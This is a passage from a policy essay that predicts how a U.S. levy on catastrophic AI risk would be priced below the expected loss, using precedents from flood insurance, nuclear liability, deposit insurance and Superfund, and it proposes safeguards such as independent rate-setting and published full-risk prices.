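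Lawmakers could avoid this by charging in proportion to revenue or by exempting small companies, which the state laws exempt from their main duties. But an exempt small company could still train a dangerous model, and Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047. A charge based on revenue would be lower for small companies, but it would not depend on how careful each company was. Large developers could then support a levy in principle while arguing for the formula that cost them least, as America's large and small banks have done over deposit insurance.

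## What the record predicts for an AI risk levy

Congress may never pass a levy on catastrophic AI risk. If it does, lawmakers and officials will have to make a series of decisions before any developer pays, and they could lower the price at each one. To see how these reductions could add up, suppose a trillion-dollar AI disaster has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year. The expected annual loss is then $5 billion, and Congress sets out to collect that much from the industry.

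### A lower estimate of the risk

The agency in charge surveys a panel of experts. Their mean estimate is 0.5 percent, but a few pessimists pull it up, and the median is 0.2 percent. The agency chooses the median because extreme answers affect it less, and the levy falls to $2 billion.

The flood program made a similar choice when it based discounted premiums on average past claims, which were about half its long-run losses. Almost all of this precedent applies to AI, and the result could be worse. Floods exposed FEMA's error, but nobody could prove that 0.2 percent was too low. The choice between a mean and a median also looks technical, so few lawmakers would have to defend it. An agency could instead overestimate the risk by filling its panel with alarmed experts, but then developers would have reason to object, with a billion dollars at stake.

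The agency must also decide which losses to count. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, including lost economic output. Deaths and destroyed property account for $56 billion of that, so an agency that counted only direct damage would price a similar attack at 37 percent of its cost. In their worst case, an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars by setting off a slowdown. The invented levy does not include the reduction that comes from counting only direct damage.

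### Risk classes and thresholds

FEMA put very different houses into one rating class and let owners keep their old rates after a flood map changed. It also charged many owners as if their buildings were safer than they were. The Cato Institute cites a 2020 New York Times investigation that found 112,480 insured buildings whose lowest floors were below the expected flood level but whose premiums did not reflect it. Their owners filed 29,639 claims between 2009 and 2018 and received more than $1 billion.

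For AI, the equivalent of the flood map is the rule that decides which models count as dangerous. The easiest rule to write is a threshold of computing power, and California's SB 53 already has one, at 10^26 training operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A levy that began at that threshold would charge nothing for them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the largest models may still exceed it (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), so the levy might apply to a developer's flagship model and miss most of the others.

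The effective-compute threshold that Trout proposes would avoid much of this problem, because it adjusts for improvements in algorithms. But the government's estimate of those improvements can go out of date too. If training became three times as efficient every year, an agency using a two-year-old estimate would count a new model at a ninth of its effective compute. Developers would know the right figure, but they would pay a higher levy if they reported it.

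Other measures have gaps as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan thinks this loss is an excellent research tool, but points out that it isn't affected by the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A charge based on loss would therefore not reflect any danger that the second stage added.

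Outdated thresholds would probably weaken an AI levy faster than outdated maps weakened flood premiums, because a definition of a dangerous model is probably out of date after three years, while a flood map may still be roughly right after 15.

### Exemptions

Owners of very small reactors owe no retrospective premium, and Congress shielded small banks from much of the cost of rebuilding the deposit insurance fund. Lawmakers already write similar exemptions into AI legislation. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, uses the same $500 million annual revenue threshold as the state laws. According to CSIS, the draft requires regular outside checks and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but includes no charge for risk.

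An exemption for small developers is therefore very likely, but its effect is harder to predict. It would leave out little of the risk if risk rises with revenue, but it could leave out much of it if a small company can train a dangerous model with modest computing power. Developers would probably also ask for exemptions for defense work and for models trained before the levy began. In the hypothetical levy, exemptions cut the charge by a quarter, to $1.5 billion.

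### The launch discount and the rate cap

Lawmakers often phase in unpopular prices. According to the Cato Institute, owners of most houses that FEMA newly mapped into a high-risk zone after April 2015 paid a discounted premium for a year, which then rose 15 percent a year. Lawmakers have delayed AI rules too. Illinois put off the main duties in its AI law by a year. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but six days earlier a new regulation postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

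Charging half price at first would look modest by comparison. It would reduce the hypothetical levy to $750 million, or 15 percent of the expected annual loss.

Congress might then cap yearly increases, as it did for flood premiums. The hardship argument would be much weaker for an AI levy, because the payers would be some of the richest companies in the world. But developers would have good reason to ask for steady, predictable premiums, as banks have long done, because a single new survey could multiply their bills.

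With the flood program's 18 percent cap, the levy would need five yearly increases to get back to $1.5 billion, which undoes only the launch discount. Reaching $5 billion would take 12 increases, and the agency would also have to correct its estimate and Congress would have to end the exemptions. Meanwhile the risk might grow. A risk that doubles every three years grows by 26 percent a year, so a levy that rises by 18 percent never catches up:

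| Years after launch | Expected annual loss | Levy with 18 percent increases | Share of the risk charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 billion | $0.75 billion | 15% |
| 3 | $10 billion | $1.2 billion | 12% |
| 6 | $20 billion | $2.0 billion | 10% |
| 9 | $40 billion | $3.3 billion | 8% |

Even the 25 percent annual premium increases in the 2012 flood act would be slightly too slow for a risk that doubled every three years. Nobody knows whether AI risk will grow that fast, and better safeguards could make it fall. But the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish alone has been doubling about every four months.

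### The expiry date

An expiry date, which Trout recommends for his program, would make a levy easy to end, because the companies that pay it would only have to block its renewal. The Superfund taxes lapsed this way. Collier and colleagues describe a related problem in flood insurance, where each reauthorization gave Congress a chance to add subsidies and reverse pricing reforms to benefit particular places.

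If the hypothetical levy started at $750 million, rose by 18 percent a year and expired after five years, it would collect about $5.4 billion. If Congress then took five years to renew it, the industry would have paid about $5.4 billion over a decade in which expected losses were $50 billion, even with no growth in the risk.

A levy's survival may depend on what payers get in return. Nuclear operators have supported Price-Anderson since 1957 because it limits their liability. Trout's levy would come with government cover against disasters, so developers would have a reason to ask for its renewal. A plain tax on AI risk would give them no such reason, and it would probably lapse, as the Superfund taxes did.

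### Who pays for the shortfall

Governments have covered disaster losses by borrowing and then canceling the debt, as Congress did for flood insurance, or by billing people who had nothing to do with the loss, as Florida does with drivers. Since governments rarely refuse to help disaster victims, taxpayers would cover much of the losses that the levy did not, which makes a low levy easier to defend. Developers could also propose to pay after a disaster, as nuclear operators do, although the disaster might ruin them before they could pay.

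This precedent applies only partly, because no levy of this size could build an adequate fund. Over 20 years, the hypothetical levy would raise $15 billion at its starting level and $100 billion at full price, a tenth of what the disaster would cost. Auditors could therefore learn little from the size of the fund about whether the price was right.

A low levy would do most of its damage by reducing what developers save when they adopt safeguards. Suppose one developer accounts for a fifth of the risk, an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and a safeguard could halve that loss. If the levy charged each company its full expected loss, the safeguard would save the developer $500 million a year. If the levy charged 15 percent of the expected loss, the safeguard would save the developer $75 million. The developer would then reject the safeguard if it cost between $75 million and $500 million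 a year, even though it would be worth more to the public than it cost.

### Flood pressure and AI pressure

| | Flood insurance | AI risk levy |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | About 4.5 million policyholders | Probably five to ten companies |
| What a payer stands to lose | Usually hundreds or thousands of dollars a year, sometimes much of a home's value | Up to billions of dollars a year |
| How payers press lawmakers | Letters, owners' groups, local officials | Lobbyists, campaign money, technical arguments, threats to move |
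| Who wants a higher price | Budget hawks, environmentalists, free-market groups | Safety groups, people hostile to AI companies, perhaps some developers |
| What reveals a low price | Claims and a growing debt | Possibly nothing until a catastrophe |

Pressure from voters who paid the premiums did the most to reverse the 2012 flood reform. An AI levy would avoid that pressure because developers would pay it, and lawmakers could even gain votes by charging an unpopular industry. But developers could still lobby, without public support, over the risk estimate, the threshold and the exemptions, which few voters follow.

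Voters also have an indirect stake in AI companies through their retirement savings. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Developers could warn that a levy would hurt those savings. A $5 billion levy is too small to hurt them much, but the warning might still persuade lawmakers.

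The comparison also has to allow for payers who ask for regulation. Flood policyholders never proposed rules for their own premiums, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. None of the five is a charge on risk. Some could cost Anthropic far more than the hypothetical levy, so its support may well be sincere, but support for rules does not show that a developer would accept a levy.

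Amodei also objects to the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers behave. If he is right, basing every company's charge on the same 0.5 percent would be unfair to careful developers and give careless ones no reason to change.

An AI levy could stay too low for much longer than flood premiums did if there were no claims. The 2005 storms left the flood program with a debt that helped push Congress into reform, but a levy that paid no claims would look profitable. Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net revenue, according to Trout and colleagues, and banks won rebates when their insurance fund looked too large. After ten years without an AI catastrophe, developers could ask for some of their money back.

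Congress might also charge too much because it needs the money. It restored the Superfund taxes to help pay for other laws. A 3 percent tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion a year. If the true annual chance of the trillion-dollar disaster were 1 in 2,000, the expected annual loss would be $500 million, and developers would be paying six times that. But because a revenue tax does not depend on risk, it can be too high in total and still charge too little for dangerous choices.

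The flood comparison is least useful for the largest disasters. An underpriced flood policy leaves a debt that taxpayers can eventually repay, but human extinction would be permanent. For a risk that large, a government might do better to forbid a dangerous training run than to charge for it.

### How far below the risk

Suppose Congress passes a levy explicitly based on catastrophic risk through ordinary legislation, with no special protection for the price. Developers would probably pay between a tenth and a half of the expected annual loss at first, as measured by the mean estimate of the government's own experts. That share would shrink if AI became more dangerous faster than the law let the levy rise.

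The upper end comes from programs with records of actual claims. Flood policyholders with discounts paid roughly 35 to 45 percent of the full price for years, and homeowners insured by Florida's Citizens paid about half to two-thirds. An AI levy could be reduced by the same caps and discounts, and nobody could check the estimate it was based on. The lower end allows for several reductions at once, as in the hypothetical levy.

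The forecast is a judgment based on a handful of programs, and the outcome could easily fall outside the range. Most banks paid nothing for deposit insurance for ten years, and American insurers have never paid for the federal terrorism guarantee, so a levy close to zero is possible. Florida's Hurricane Catastrophe Fund has charged insurers for all of its modeled losses, so a levy above half is also possible, especially if developers get something valuable in return. A revenue tax could be set at any level.

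### Safeguards that might protect the price

The reductions in the invented levy multiply together, so correcting any one of them raises the levy by a predictable amount. If the agency used the mean estimate but Congress kept the exemptions and the launch discount, the levy would rise from $750 million to $1.9 billion. Dropping only the launch discount would instead raise it to $1.5 billion, and dropping only the exemptions would raise it to $1 billion. In this example, protecting the estimate raises the levy most.

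Independent rate-setting is the most direct safeguard for the risk estimate. Collier and colleagues recommend that their proposed federal reinsurer have a long authorization, a scientific board with staggered terms, and an outside panel that regularly reviews the models. They concede that no public reinsurer could be completely immune to political pressure, especially as presidents gain more control over federal agencies.

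The evidence suggests that such a board can protect its risk estimates from political pressure better than it can protect the price. FEMA is not independent, but its new flood estimates have survived five years of opposition, while Congress still limits how fast FEMA can raise premiums to match them. Florida's fund kept charging for its modeled losses while the legislature temporarily removed the extra 25 percent charged on top. The FDIC, an independent agency, waited about five years for permission to charge every bank.

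An AI board would also have trouble finding members because, as Trout points out, virtually all of the relevant expertise is in the industry. Outsiders might not understand the newest models, and some insiders might have worked for the companies the board charged, or hope to work for them. Florida's practice of giving little weight to the highest and lowest estimates would make the board harder to manipulate, but with a risk like AI's it would also remove much of the tail risk from the price.

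Publishing the full-risk price of an AI levy would help voters and auditors see how far below it lawmakers had set the levy. Once FEMA could calculate full prices for flood insurance, GAO could tell Congress what a lower cap on premium increases would cost, and Congress has not passed one. But publication alone is a weak safeguard, since Citizens' premiums stayed below the rates its actuaries calculated for most of fifteen years.

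Publication probably does more when people don't know a gap exists. From 2019, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required its insurers to state whether each policy covered cyberattacks. CSIS says the rule led to some new exclusions but also exposed hidden gaps that insurers could then price and fill. For an AI levy, the agency could publish the mean and median estimates, the kinds of loss it counted, and the charge before and after each exemption and discount. In the invented levy, anyone could then see how the charge fell from $5 billion to $750 million and ask who approved each step.

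Open subsidies would make Congress pay for the discounts it wanted. To help small developers and reduce charges at launch, it would have to appropriate the $500 million and $750 million that those discounts take out of the invented levy. Careful developers would still face the full price if the subsidy did not depend on their risk. The idea is sound, but governments have little experience of sustaining such payments. The Treasury's yearly payments for flood discounts ended after about a decade, while the discounts continued. Congress has done better with federal loans since its 1990 budget reform.

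The government could check its price against the premiums that insurers charge for private layers. Trout describes a 1981 study that used nuclear insurers' premiums to work out how often the insurers expected a serious reactor accident. The implied rate was about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the government's main study had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992, a federal study of actual events found that the insurers had been closer.

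The insurers' figure implies about ten serious accidents in 4,000 reactor-years, which is roughly 100 reactors running for 40 years. But no American power reactor has suffered serious core damage since Three Mile Island. The insurers may still have judged the older plants well, because reactors became safer after 1979 and premiums include a margin above the expected loss. Their price was most useful as evidence that the official estimate for those plants was far too low.

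Private prices can also be much too low. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in business policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as it had before. Trout also warns that insurers competing for new customers may underprice AI cover. He suggests requiring insurers to hold a strong financial rating, which would give them a reason to resist customers' demands for lower premiums.

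Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects AI catastrophe cover to cost about 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout a year, and to become scarce much above $500 million. At 8 percent, $500 million of cover would cost $40 million a year. If insurers charged six times their expected loss, that price would imply about a 1.3 percent chance each year of paying the full amount. This is useful evidence about a $500 million accident, but it hardly helps with a $1 trillion one.

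The government may learn more from changes in a private price than from its level. If insurers doubled their price for the same cover while the official risk estimate stayed flat, the agency would have to explain why, though insurers might have raised the price because capital was short. Collier and colleagues reject catastrophe bond prices as a benchmark for their public reinsurer because those prices combine expected losses with the cost of private capital.

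Automatic adjustment has the best record of keeping a charge from shrinking unnoticed. It has kept the nuclear operators' retrospective premium in line with inflation. The Superfund chemical taxes had no such rule, and Congress had to double their rates when it restored them.

Adjusting an AI levy for inflation would not be enough, because the risk could grow much faster than prices. But tying the levy to a single measure of ability could raise it too quickly. If it followed the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish alone, and this kept doubling every four months, the $750 million levy would reach $6 billion after one year and $48 billion after two. Developers would quickly appeal to Congress, and could reasonably argue that longer tasks do not translate directly into more danger.

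Trout's yearly survey is a better basis for the levy, because experts can consider both models' abilities and their safeguards. Congress could let each new survey change the levy without a vote. It could also cap increases, provided the cap was well above 18 percent and any increase above it carried over to later years. No government has tried this for a risk without claims. Bank premiums suggest that an automatic rule can raise charges just when the payers are weakest, so an AI levy might jump after a serious accident had already cut developers' revenue.

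### Early signs of underpricing

A catastrophe would be a terrible way to discover that the levy was too low. Several things could give a warning sooner, though each could have an innocent explanation:

- The agency publishes one estimate of the risk and stops reporting the range, or it switches from the mean to the median when the mean rises.
- The most capable new models fall just below the threshold, or the share of AI revenue that comes from models subject to the levy falls. Better training methods could cause this without anyone trying to avoid the charge.
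- Private insurers raise their prices for AI catastrophe cover or withdraw it, while the levy stays flat.
- Developers hardly ever ask the agency to lower their bills because they have bought a new safeguard. Either the levy is too small to influence them or it does not depend on what they do.
- AI does more of the work of building new AI, while people oversee a smaller share of what AI agents do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track both, along with how companies divide up their computing power. A developer that reports its own figures has a reason to present them well. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check them from inside the company.
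- Near misses become more frequent or more serious without affecting the next estimate. A fall in reports could also be a bad sign if the levy gives developers a reason to look less hard.
- Congress extends the levy for a few months at a time, or considers rebates because there has been no disaster.

The agency could start recording most of these before the first payment came due. If it waited until the launch discount ended, it would have no earlier figures to compare with the first full bills.
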